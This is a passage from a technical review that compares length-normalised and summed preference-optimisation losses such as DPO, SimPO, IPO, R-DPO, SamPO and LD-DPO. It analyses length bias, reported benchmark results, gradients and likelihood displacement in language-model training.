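| Ratio (DPO) | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| Averaged ratio (length-normalised DPO) | 21.0% | 21.7% |

On Mistral-Base, averaging added 4.9 points without a reference and 5.9 with one. Using a reference added 3.2 points when log-probabilities were totalled and 4.2 when they were averaged. Full SimPO reached 21.5% with its tuned target margin, and length-normalised DPO, which combines averaging with a reference, came within half a point of that.

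On Mistral-Instruct, averaging over tokens and scoring relative to the reference model each improved on the total score, but doing both was worse than doing just one. Averaging lowered DPO's win rate by 5.1 points. The raw win rate also fell, from 24.9% to 20.9%, but the Arena-Hard result fell by only 0.7 points. The 19.1% for the total score is doubtful, since Wu and colleagues measured a much higher figure, but this doesn't affect the drop from DPO to length-normalised DPO.

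Meng and colleagues point to the training pairs, since Mistral-Instruct's own answers had less length bias to correct than UltraFeedback's. This can explain why averaging didn't help, but not why it lowered the score by five points. If both responses in a pair have n tokens, length-normalised DPO is identical to ordinary DPO with β/n in place of β. If all pairs also had about the same length, a well-chosen β would make the two losses nearly identical. The drop must therefore have another cause. The new β may not have suited the model, or the variation in length between prompts may have mattered, since averaging strengthens the penalty for prompts with short answers and weakens it for those with long ones. Meng and colleagues don't state the β of the averaged runs, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

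### The Tulu 3 trials

The developers of the open Tulu 3 models compared several methods later in 2024 by training an early supervised checkpoint on UltraFeedback. The checkpoint averaged 55.7 on a broad set of benchmarks, and only length-normalised DPO improved on it. Two SimPO runs averaged 51.8 and 52.9, and the better of two PPO runs averaged 55.5. The table shows the DPO runs.

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
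|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

The settings mattered more than the choice of loss. Length-normalised DPO produced both the best and the worst result in the comparison, and only two of its six runs beat the checkpoint. In the four runs that used the same learning rate and number of epochs as ordinary DPO, the score rose steadily with β. The highest β was 15, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.05 per token on an average UltraFeedback answer. That run scored within half a point of ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1.

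The developers ran ordinary DPO once and the averaged version six times. The best result came from an averaged run trained for one epoch instead of three, which they didn't try with ordinary DPO. The trials gave them a good reason to choose that setup, but they are weak evidence that averaging itself caused the improvement.

The final 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model uses the same β, learning rate and number of epochs as the best run in the table. The 70-billion-parameter model uses a lower learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁷.

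### Two tests that rescaled β

In the summarisation experiment, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a reward model and used it both to label the preference pairs and to grade the results. They repeated each method at its best β. With averaging, the reward rose more slowly at first, went higher than with the summed log-ratios, and then settled at a similar level. The summaries were shorter early in training but longer by the end of the second epoch.

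All the methods eventually exploited the reward model, and the averaged ones did so more visibly, producing summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation. When Grinsztajn and colleagues left out the last half-epoch to exclude this, averaging gave higher rewards at a given length. Their evidence for averaging therefore depends on stopping early. It also consists of reward-model scores, with no human or independent judge.

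Huang and colleagues tested averaging in 2026 as a variation on their method, AttentionPO. Before training, they prompt the starting model to judge which response in a pair is better and measure how much attention each token receives when the model gives its answer. They use these measurements to weight the tokens' log-ratios. The usual version multiplies the weighted average by the response's length to keep the scale of ordinary DPO, and the averaged version omits this factor. If all tokens had equal weights, the usual version would be DPO and the averaged version would be length-normalised DPO.

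They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| AttentionPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| AttentionPO with averaging | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.79 | 44.6% |

In this test, Huang and colleagues raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 because averaging weakens the penalty. The responses averaged about 360 tokens, so the new value amounts to 0.0056 per token, almost the same as before. A mismatch of scale is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, they present 2.0 as a correction for scale rather than the result of a search, so another value might have done better.

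They conclude that averaging significantly hurts performance on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. However, the length-controlled win rate, the only one of the four measures that corrects for length, rose by 1.2 points, so shorter answers could account for part of the pattern. The 7.5-point fall on Arena-Hard is still large, and shorter answers could also have left out useful detail.

Averaging helped most clearly on UltraFeedback's original pairs. For the two models trained on their own answers, the results were negative or mixed. In Huang and colleagues' data, the chosen answers averaged 357 tokens and the rejected ones 366, so there was little length bias to remove.

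### The IPO correction

Whether a loss sums or averages can be unclear even to the people implementing it. IPO's loss for a pair is

(chosen log-ratio − rejected log-ratio − 1/(2τ))²

where τ sets the target for the gap between the log-ratios. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that the original paper tested IPO only on bandits, which are simple choice problems without text, and didn't discuss averaging. Hugging Face's TRL, an open-source library for preference training, at first summed the log-ratios over tokens. A later correction changed the sums to averages. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*, a series of guides to preference methods, told readers to install the development version of TRL to use IPO because of a "discrepancy", which was probably this one.

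The correction has a larger effect on IPO than it would on DPO, because IPO has a finite target. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. If both responses have 250 tokens, this gap is 0.02 per token when the log-ratios are summed, but 5 per token when they are averaged. A gap of 5 per token changes the relative probability of a typical token by a factor of about 150. Without a new τ, the model would have to move 250 times as far to reach the corrected loss's target.

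Retuning removes most of this difference. The best settings that Grinsztajn and colleagues found for IPO imply a target of 50 for the summed log-ratios and about 1.7 for the averaged ones. The two targets are equivalent for a summary of 30 tokens.

This history also makes some published comparisons harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues give IPO's formula with summed log-ratios, but they based their training code on Hugging Face's alignment handbook, so their IPO results may come from the averaged version. They searched values of τ from 0.01 to 1, which correspond to targets from 50 down to 0.5. A target of 0.5 would be very small for a sum over hundreds of tokens but substantial for an average.

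### Use in recent models

Length-normalised DPO is still in use at the end of 2026. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, describe a one-billion-parameter mathematics model that solves 94% of the problems in the AIME 2026 competition. After training the model to imitate a larger one, they ran one epoch of length-normalised DPO with β = 5, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each (about 18,000 pairs). The chosen solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

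Both Qwen models wrote out their reasoning, so the responses could be very long, and the training setup allowed up to 65,536 tokens per sequence. With summed log-ratios, differences in length can then affect the margin. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.001, the sum rises by 12 for a 12,000-token solution and by 4 for a 4,000-token one. At β = 0.1, this difference alone would shift the margin by 0.8. Averaging prevents this. Prignano and colleagues give a similar reason for averaging, that the preference signal should not favor shorter or longer responses.

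They chose the same β as the Tulu 3 developers, but it has a different effect at this length. On a 10,000-token solution, β = 5 weights each token's log-ratio by only 0.0005. Their peak learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, was also six times the rate for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The model's final score is weak evidence of this stage's effect, because three rounds of reinforcement learning and two of supervised fine-tuning followed it.

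Tulu 3's success is similarly hard to credit to its loss, since its preference data was also strong. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open preference datasets with all training settings held constant. On a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, the Tulu 3 data raised the average benchmark score from 50.1 to 54.0, while UltraFeedback raised it to 51.4.

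Ordinary DPO is probably still more common than the length-normalised version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says this is the case in production, and that length normalisation reduces length gaming on benchmarks but can hurt instruction-following. The mixed results above are compatible with that advice, though they come from only a few models.

Khorasani and colleagues built a more elaborate loss on the averaged ratio score in September 2026. Their data records how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response, and the loss uses this strength to set a target for each pair:

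loss = −log σ((averaged ratio margin − τ m) / q(x))

Here m is larger for stronger preferences, and τ sets how much this strength counts, which differs from its meaning in IPO. Each prompt x has a scale q(x) between 0.5 and 2. A larger q(x) makes the loss less sensitive to how far the margin is from its target, which is useful if judgments on that prompt are unreliable.

A small network predicts q(x) from the prompt. To train it, Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five groups and trained five auxiliary models, each without one group. They measured how far each model's margins were from the targets on the group left out of its training. With summed log-ratios, the effects of length can look like unreliability in these measurements. They prove that two prompts can get different scales just because response lengths vary more for one of them, and that averaging removes this effect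 in a simplified setting.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reward model rated the new method's answers above those of a matched DPO model 68% of the time on one set of 400 prompts and 65% of the time on another set of 800. The new method's answers were also shorter on average. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. The new method differs from DPO in its target, prompt scale and averaging, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from averaging.

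## Where length bias comes from

Preference training often makes a model's answers longer, sometimes far longer than the answers it learned from. Length bias can come from the people or models who labelled the pairs, if they preferred longer responses; from the loss, if it lets length affect the margin; and from the judge that tests the finished model, if it rewards length. All three raise the same numbers in a results table, but changing the score can remove only the part that the loss causes.

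### Length in the data and in the judge

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) reports average response lengths for two datasets with human labels. The chosen responses are only 5% longer than the rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and only 8% longer in the Reddit summarisation data (37.9 against 35.2).

Some of the preference for longer answers is reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to remove this preference. In one, researchers balanced the lengths in a preference dataset, and their reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another team balanced the same dataset and lost only 3.2 points. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because length also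 helped to predict the labels in the test data.

The AlpacaEval 2 tests with concise and detailed prompts already showed a judge model favoring longer answers. Park and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 compared 13-billion-parameter models with an older OpenAI model. The win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in the answers. That alone doesn't prove bias, since the better models may also have written richer answers. But Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which only the requested length changed, and one model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%.

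In tests by Meng and colleagues using Mistral-Instruct, CPO beat SimPO by 22.6% to 21.0% on Arena-Hard, which has no length correction, but CPO's answers were about 50% longer. On AlpacaEval 2 with length control, SimPO led by more than 8 points. Because GPT-4 also graded UltraFeedback, its bias toward longer answers can affect both the training and the test.

### Splitting the margin in two

To see what the loss adds, suppose the chosen response has n tokens with an average score of a per token, and the rejected response has m tokens with an average of b. For the total score, a and b are average log-probabilities. For the ratio score, they are average log-ratios to the reference model. Before multiplication by β, a loss that sums over tokens has the margin an − bm, which splits into two parts:

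an − bm = (a − b)(n + m)/2 + (a + b)(n − m)/2

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the terms am and bn cancel. The quality term, which contains a − b, multiplies the difference between the two per-token scores by the mean length of the responses. The length term, which contains a + b, multiplies the difference in length by the mean of the two scores, (a + b)/2. The length term is zero if the responses have equal lengths or if one score is the negative of the other.

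The table applies this to the worked pair after its small training step. The chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100. The last column swaps the lengths and keeps the per-token scores.

| Score | a | b | Quality term | Length term | Margin before β | Margin with lengths swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.88 | −1.01 | 19.5 | −94.5 | −75 | 114 |
| Ratio | 0.02 | −0.01 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
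| Averaged | −0.88 | −1.01 | 0.13 | – | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Averaged ratio | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | – | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Under the total score, the common level is about −1 per token. It cannot be positive, so the length term always counts against the longer response. Here the length term is almost five times the quality term. Under the ratio score, the common level starts at zero and changes only through training, so the length term is small at first.

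The averaged scores have no length term, because their margin is a − b. Length can still affect the margin indirectly, for example if long texts are more predictable per token than short ones.

### Does DPO favor longer chosen responses?

A common explanation for DPO's long answers is that DPO overestimates the reward of the chosen response when it is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when it is shorter. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* and add that the overestimated pairs contribute more to training.

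The first claim is only sometimes true. In each row below, a is 0.03 higher than b, so the quality term is always 4.5 and only the common level differs.

| Effect of training | a | b | Margin, chosen 200 and rejected 100 tokens | Margin, chosen 100 and rejected 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both more likely | 0.05 | 0.02 | 8 | 1 |
| Chosen up, rejected down equally | 0.015 | −0.015 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
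| Both less likely | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1 | 8 |

If both responses have become more likely, the pair with the longer chosen response gets the larger margin, as Lu and colleagues expect, but if both have become less likely, the pair with the shorter chosen response does. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, so the usual claim can be backwards for much of a training run.

The claim about contributions to training has a different problem, which is that a pair's gradient weight shrinks as its margin grows. At β = 0.1, the two pairs in the top row have margins of 0.8 and 0.1 and weights of 0.31 and 0.48, so the pair with the "overestimated" reward gets less weight. However, a longer response still contributes more token gradients to each update, which could favor length regardless of the margin.

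Lu and colleagues tested their explanation on two subsets of UltraFeedback, each with about 27,000 pairs. The chosen response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They started with a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model that averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks. They trained it on each subset with DPO and, separately, with SamPO, their own method, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses.

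| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Training with DPO on pairs whose chosen response was always the shorter one cut the model's IFEval score from 37.2 to 6.0. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check. A model trained with SamPO on the same pairs scored 33.9, so the data can't be the whole cause of the drop.

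Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to underestimated rewards. The length term suggests a more specific mechanism. If training makes every token less likely by the same amount c, the quality term stays at zero, but the margin still rises by c(m − n) whenever the rejected response is longer. On this subset, DPO could lower the loss on every pair just by making all text less likely. On the other subset, it could do so by making all text more likely, but it would soon reach a limit because log-probabilities can't exceed zero. This would explain why the model collapsed on only one subset, but it is an inference from the formula.

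### The length penalty in R-DPO

Park and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models with DPO on the dialogue and summarisation data, using three values of β. The models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β made them longer. Since the chosen responses were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones, DPO must have amplified the bias in the data.

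Their remedy, R-DPO, adds a penalty of α for each token to the RLHF objective:

average of [r(x, y) − α|y|] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where |y| is the length of the response. The derivation follows DPO's, with r − α|y| in place of r. The best model is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − α|y|) / β) / Z(x)

and solving for the judges' reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α|y| + β log Z(x)

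Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z(x) and leaves

loss = −log σ(ratio margin + α(n − m))

If the chosen response is longer, the added term lowers the loss from the start, so the pair has less influence. With α = 0.01, the value Park and colleagues used for dialogue, the pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. At the optimum with β = 0.1, each extra token makes a response about 10% less likely than under DPO.

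R-DPO doesn't remove the length term from the ratio margin. The total effect of length becomes

(β(a + b)/2 + α)(n − m)

so the penalty cancels DPO's own length term only if the two responses' average log-ratios have a mean of exactly −α/β. What R-DPO corrects is the judges' preference for length. The loss treats part of each verdict as a reward for length, and the penalty then subtracts it.

In the dialogue experiment, DPO's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked there, and further training only increased length and KL divergence. The R-DPO model improved throughout two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than DPO, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly learns to write long answers, which the GPT-4 judge rewards, and then fails to learn subtler preferences.

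Park and colleagues also compared models whose answers had similar lengths. R-DPO models with a small β beat plain DPO with β = 0.5 by close to 20% in dialogue and 15% in summarisation. Lamparth and colleagues point out that these comparisons change β as well as the length penalty. With β held at 0.05, the penalty lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues call the decreases on summaries statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this one is significant. The judge's own preference for longer answers could explain some of this decrease.

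Meng and colleagues found smaller effects on larger models. R-DPO shortened AlpacaEval 2 answers by 1% to 10% compared with DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose by 2.3 points on Mistral-Base and changed by less than a point on the other three models.

Park and colleagues also found weak or no correlation between the ratio score and length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score on the trained models' own answers. They take this as a sign that DPO exploits its implicit reward outside the training data, much as reinforcement learning exploits a reward model.

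However, part of this correlation would arise even if the model had no preference for length. When a model samples its own answers, the average of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so the ratio score of a sampled answer tends to rise with every token. That would also explain why the length penalty didn't remove the correlation. The doubling of the answers' length is much better evidence of exploitation.

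### SamPO

SamPO leaves out some of the longer response's tokens. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, it picks 100 of the 200 at random and sums the log-ratios of those alone. On average, the margin becomes

min(n, m) × (a − b)

which has no length term. For the worked pair it is 3 before β, in either order. SamPO is thus length-normalised DPO with a β that grows with the shorter response's length, plus some random noise.

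Lu and colleagues also tried averaging each response's log-ratios and multiplying the difference by the pair's mean length. This is exactly the quality term by itself, so comparing it with DPO isolates the effect of the length term. They trained the Tulu 2 model on all of UltraFeedback and measured answers on AlpacaEval 2. (Their tables call R-DPO "length-normed DPO", although it doesn't divide by length.)

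| Training | Answer length in tokens | Length-controlled win rate | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 10.0% | 49.7 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 52.8 |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4% | 52.6 |
| Quality term only | 283 | 14.5% | 52.4 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 53.0 |

DPO added 110 tokens to the average answer, but the quality term alone added 21, so the length term seems to have caused most of the growth for this model. The win rate barely changed.

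SamPO makes this less certain. It has no length term on average either, yet it added 77 tokens. It scales the margin by the shorter length instead of the mean, which acts like a smaller β, and a smaller β tends to make answers longer. Its random sampling may also contribute. With only one run of each method, it's hard to tell how much of the difference is chance.

Results on other models vary. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO left the average length unchanged at about 420 tokens, while SamPO cut it to 375 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.2% to 32.0%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a Pythia model trained with SamPO wrote 113 tokens on average, compared with 250 for DPO, and won 82.8% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 74.5% for DPO. But on Reddit summaries, SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens compared with 54.

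Lu and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 480,000 pairs and had human annotators mark its answers as acceptable or incorrect. The average acceptance rate was 78.2% with SamPO, 72.0% with DPO and 70.0% for the starting model.

### LD-DPO

In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) keep all the tokens but give some of them less weight. Their method, LD-DPO, counts the longer response's tokens in full up to the length of the shorter response and gives each later token a weight of α, which lies between 0 and 1. This α is unrelated to the α in R-DPO.

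If the trained model and the reference get the same discount, and the score per token is even throughout each response, the length term's multiplier n − m shrinks to α(n − m). For the worked pair, the margins before β for the two orders of length are:

| α | Chosen 200, rejected 100 tokens | Chosen 100, rejected 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |

At α = 0, the loss ignores the end of the longer response, including its end-of-sequence token. The best values of α for the instruction-tuned models were 0.3 for Llama 2, 0.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Qwen2. Since zero was never best, Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that the extra text also reflects real preferences.

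One proposed explanation for why DPO produces long answers is based on the gradient of its loss. The derivative with respect to π(chosen) is π(rejected) / π(chosen) times as large as the derivative with respect to π(rejected), ignoring sign. A longer response usually has a much lower probability, so according to this explanation, DPO mainly raises the probability of the chosen response when that response is longer. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly lowers its probability, which is expected to have little effect on length.

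The formula correctly describes changes in raw probability, but training changes the model's parameters. A given change in log-probability changes the raw probability in proportion to that raw probability, which cancels the ratio. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are −βσ(−margin) and +βσ(−margin), which are equal in size whatever the lengths of the responses.

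Their ablation also contradicts the argument. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, discounting only long chosen responses made AlpacaEval 2 answers 41 tokens shorter than DPO's, discounting only long rejected responses made them 42 tokens shorter, and discounting both made them 85 tokens shorter. Pairs with a longer rejected response therefore contributed about as much to the length of DPO's answers as pairs with a longer chosen response.

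The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average answer lengths in tokens for three of their six models.

| Training | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Qwen2-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4%, 167 | 38.3%, 326 | 34.1%, 373 |
| DPO | 12.6%, 235 | 40.2%, 393 | 35.6%, 437 |
| R-DPO | 12.2%, 155 | 41.1%, 318 | 38.9%, 365 |
| SimPO | 10.0%, 194 | 39.1%, 374 | 35.1%, 430 |
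| SamPO | 14.6%, 200 | 40.8%, 368 | 37.1%, 399 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8%, 144 | 44.0%, 308 | 40.9%, 356 |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate on all six models, and its answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's. However, Liu, Bai and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.1 and found a different best value for each model, while the other methods seem to have had one fixed setting each. SimPO in particular is sensitive to its settings, so the comparison probably overstates LD-DPO's advantage, which makes the ranking less convincing than the reduction in length.

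### LMPO

LMPO starts from SimPO's averaged score, which has no length term, and replaces the constant target margin with one that depends on length. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, define the target as

(1 − p(chosen)) × (1 − (p(chosen) − p(rejected))⁵)

Here p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, raised to the power of the mean length of the pair's two responses divided by the length of that response. They then standardise the target over training and multiply it by a constant λ.

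The extra factor makes p larger for the longer response. Before training, the target for the worked pair is 0.49 when the chosen response is longer and 0.74 when it is shorter. LMPO therefore trains more strongly on pairs with a shorter chosen response, as R-DPO does. The fifth power changes the target by less than 1% in this example.

On Mistral-Base, raising LMPO's λ from 0.05 to 1 shortened AlpacaEval 2 answers from 1,751 to 1,351 (probably characters). The length-controlled win rate rose from 16.1% to 20.9%, but the raw win rate barely changed. In Li, Xia and colleagues' own run, SimPO reached 17.7% with an answer length of 1,803, whereas Meng and colleagues had reported 21.5% for it. On the other three models, LMPO and SimPO were within 0.3 points of each other, and LMPO's answers ranged from about the same length as SimPO's to 20% shorter.

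Llama-3-Base is an exception. On Arena-Hard, LMPO's answers averaged 1,114 tokens, against 877 for SimPO. Li, Xia and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which sometimes adds a second start token, but one extra token can't account for a gap of more than 200. When they removed the length factor from the target, the average fell to 843, so the part of LMPO meant to control length may have increased it on this model.

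### Correlations and actual lengths

Researchers often judge length bias by how a model scores existing responses, because this takes less compute than generating new ones. The correlations given earlier between average log-probability and length were 0.82 for the total score with a target margin, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues also found that the starting model's correlation was close to SimPO's, so by this measure the averaged score adds almost no length bias.

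The same models' answers on AlpacaEval 2 don't follow this order:

| Training | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 914 | 1,676 | 1,082 | 1,920 |
| DPO | 1,477 | 1,808 | 1,585 | 1,883 |
| R-DPO | 1,335 | 1,784 | 1,529 | 1,854 |
| SimPO | 1,868 | 2,193 | 1,795 | 1,825 |
| CPO | 1,827 | 3,245 | 2,495 | 2,166 |

Models trained with SimPO wrote answers 13% to 26% longer than those trained with DPO in three cases and 3% shorter in the fourth. CPO, which uses the total score with a supervised term, produced the longest answers on every model except Mistral-Base. The correlation describes texts that other models wrote, and a model's scores for those texts can depend little on length even if its own answers are long.

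Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. That holds for three of these models, but the raw rate is higher on Mistral-Instruct (34.8% versus 32.1%).

Averaging can also lead to very short answers. In Lu and colleagues' test on Anthropic's dialogue data, SimPO's replies averaged 15 tokens. In one example, the preferred response offered to provide some links, while SimPO's whole reply was "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's replies to the starting model's 79% of the time. Without a length term, the loss doesn't reward length directly, but it also doesn't determine how long the answers will be.

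### When a correction moves the bias

A model that can no longer gain from length may exploit something else instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with the reward

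reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

for λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of each. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage.

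Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes extra words, while reward models tend to score confident wording higher. Once length is penalized, dropping the hedges reduces the penalty and can also raise the score. The rise in confidence fits this explanation, but accuracy may have fallen for a different reason, since shorter answers leave less room for reasoning before the model states a fact.

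The experiment didn't use a pair loss, but its penalty has the same form as the one in R-DPO's objective, so R-DPO could have the same side effect, though nobody seems to have checked. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for reward biases, including R-DPO, SimPO, SamPO and LMPO, and found none whose evaluation included confidence in the trained model's own answers.

They also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true reward of every response is known. They recommend sampling answers from models trained with and without the correction and comparing at least the answers' length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user).

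Sycophancy is on the list because sycophantic responses can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore favor agreement, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO runs.

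## Gradients, falling probabilities and drift

A loss changes a model only through its gradient, so the gradient shows how each score affects a single update. It also explains why the chosen response often becomes less likely during training meant to favor it.

### The gradient of each score

For the total score, the gradient of the logistic pair loss is

∇loss = −β w [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

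where w = σ(−margin) is the pair's gradient weight. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient. Each update therefore pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, both with strength βw.

The gradient has the same formula for the ratio score. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so their gradient is zero and they affect only the margin inside w. The reference therefore changes the size of a pair's update but not its direction.

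Averaging also changes the part in brackets:

∇loss = −β w [∇log π(chosen) / n_c − ∇log π(rejected) / n_r]

For SimPO, w is σ(γ − margin). For length-normalised DPO, w is σ(−margin), with the margin measured relative to the reference.

The table applies these formulas to the worked pair at the start of training, when the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The last two columns show how strongly training pushes on each token's log-probability.

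| Score | β | Pair weight | Each chosen token (up) | Each rejected token (down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Ratio | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Averaged, γ = 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Averaged ratio | 5 | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

Adaptive optimisers cancel much of the difference in scale between rows, so the comparison within each row matters more. Summed scores give every token the same push, so the longer response gets twice as much in total. Averaged scores give the two responses equal totals, so each token of the shorter response gets twice the push of a token in the longer one. Meng and colleagues conclude from the same formulas that long responses can dominate DPO's updates.

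### When training on a pair fades

The logistic loss never gives a pair a weight of zero, but a weight of 0.01 is small enough to count as the end of useful learning. The weight falls to 0.01 at a margin of 4.6, or 4.6 + γ for SimPO. The table below shows how much the log-probability gap (chosen minus rejected) would have to change for the worked pair to reach that margin. The last column assumes that every chosen token gains and every rejected token loses the same amount.

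| Score | Gap at the start | Gap at a weight of 0.01 | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, β = 0.1 | −80 in total | +46 in total | 0.42 |
| Ratio, β = 0.1 | −80 in total | −34 in total | 0.15 |
| Averaged, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.1 on average | 2.8 on average | 1.35 |
| Averaged ratio, β = 5 | 0.1 on average | 1.0 on average | 0.46 |

Under the ratio score, learning tapers off before the chosen response becomes more probable than the rejected one. Lowering β to 0.01 would raise the change per token to about 1.5, close to SimPO's figure.

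SimPO's change can't be symmetrical, because the chosen tokens' average log-probability starts at −0.9 and can't rise above zero. Training usually ends long before a typical pair gets this far.

SLiC-HF's hinge loss and IPO's squared loss, by contrast, have definite stopping points.

### How both probabilities can fall

The example for the total score showed that the gap between two responses' scores can grow while both responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Several groups had already observed it in DPO training.

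The gradient shows when it happens. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small update with a summed score, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

chosen: g_c · g_c − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − g_r · g_r

The first line minus the second is the squared length of g_c − g_r, so the gap never shrinks. But the chosen response loses probability whenever g_c · g_r is larger than g_c · g_c. This can happen when the two responses are similar, because an update that makes one less likely then also makes the other less likely.

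A toy example with one-word answers shows where the probability goes. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and it has another list for each token in its vocabulary. The better a token's list matches the hidden embedding, the more likely the token. Suppose each list has one number, and a token's number measures how negative the word is: 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, away from negation. For a step of size 1, the tokens' scores before conversion to probabilities change by −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" also becomes more likely relative to both.

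The example leaves out changes to the token lists, and those changes push "No" up. Razin and colleagues include both effects. They treat every hidden embedding as a free parameter and study only the immediate direction of change, so their theory doesn't predict a whole training run.

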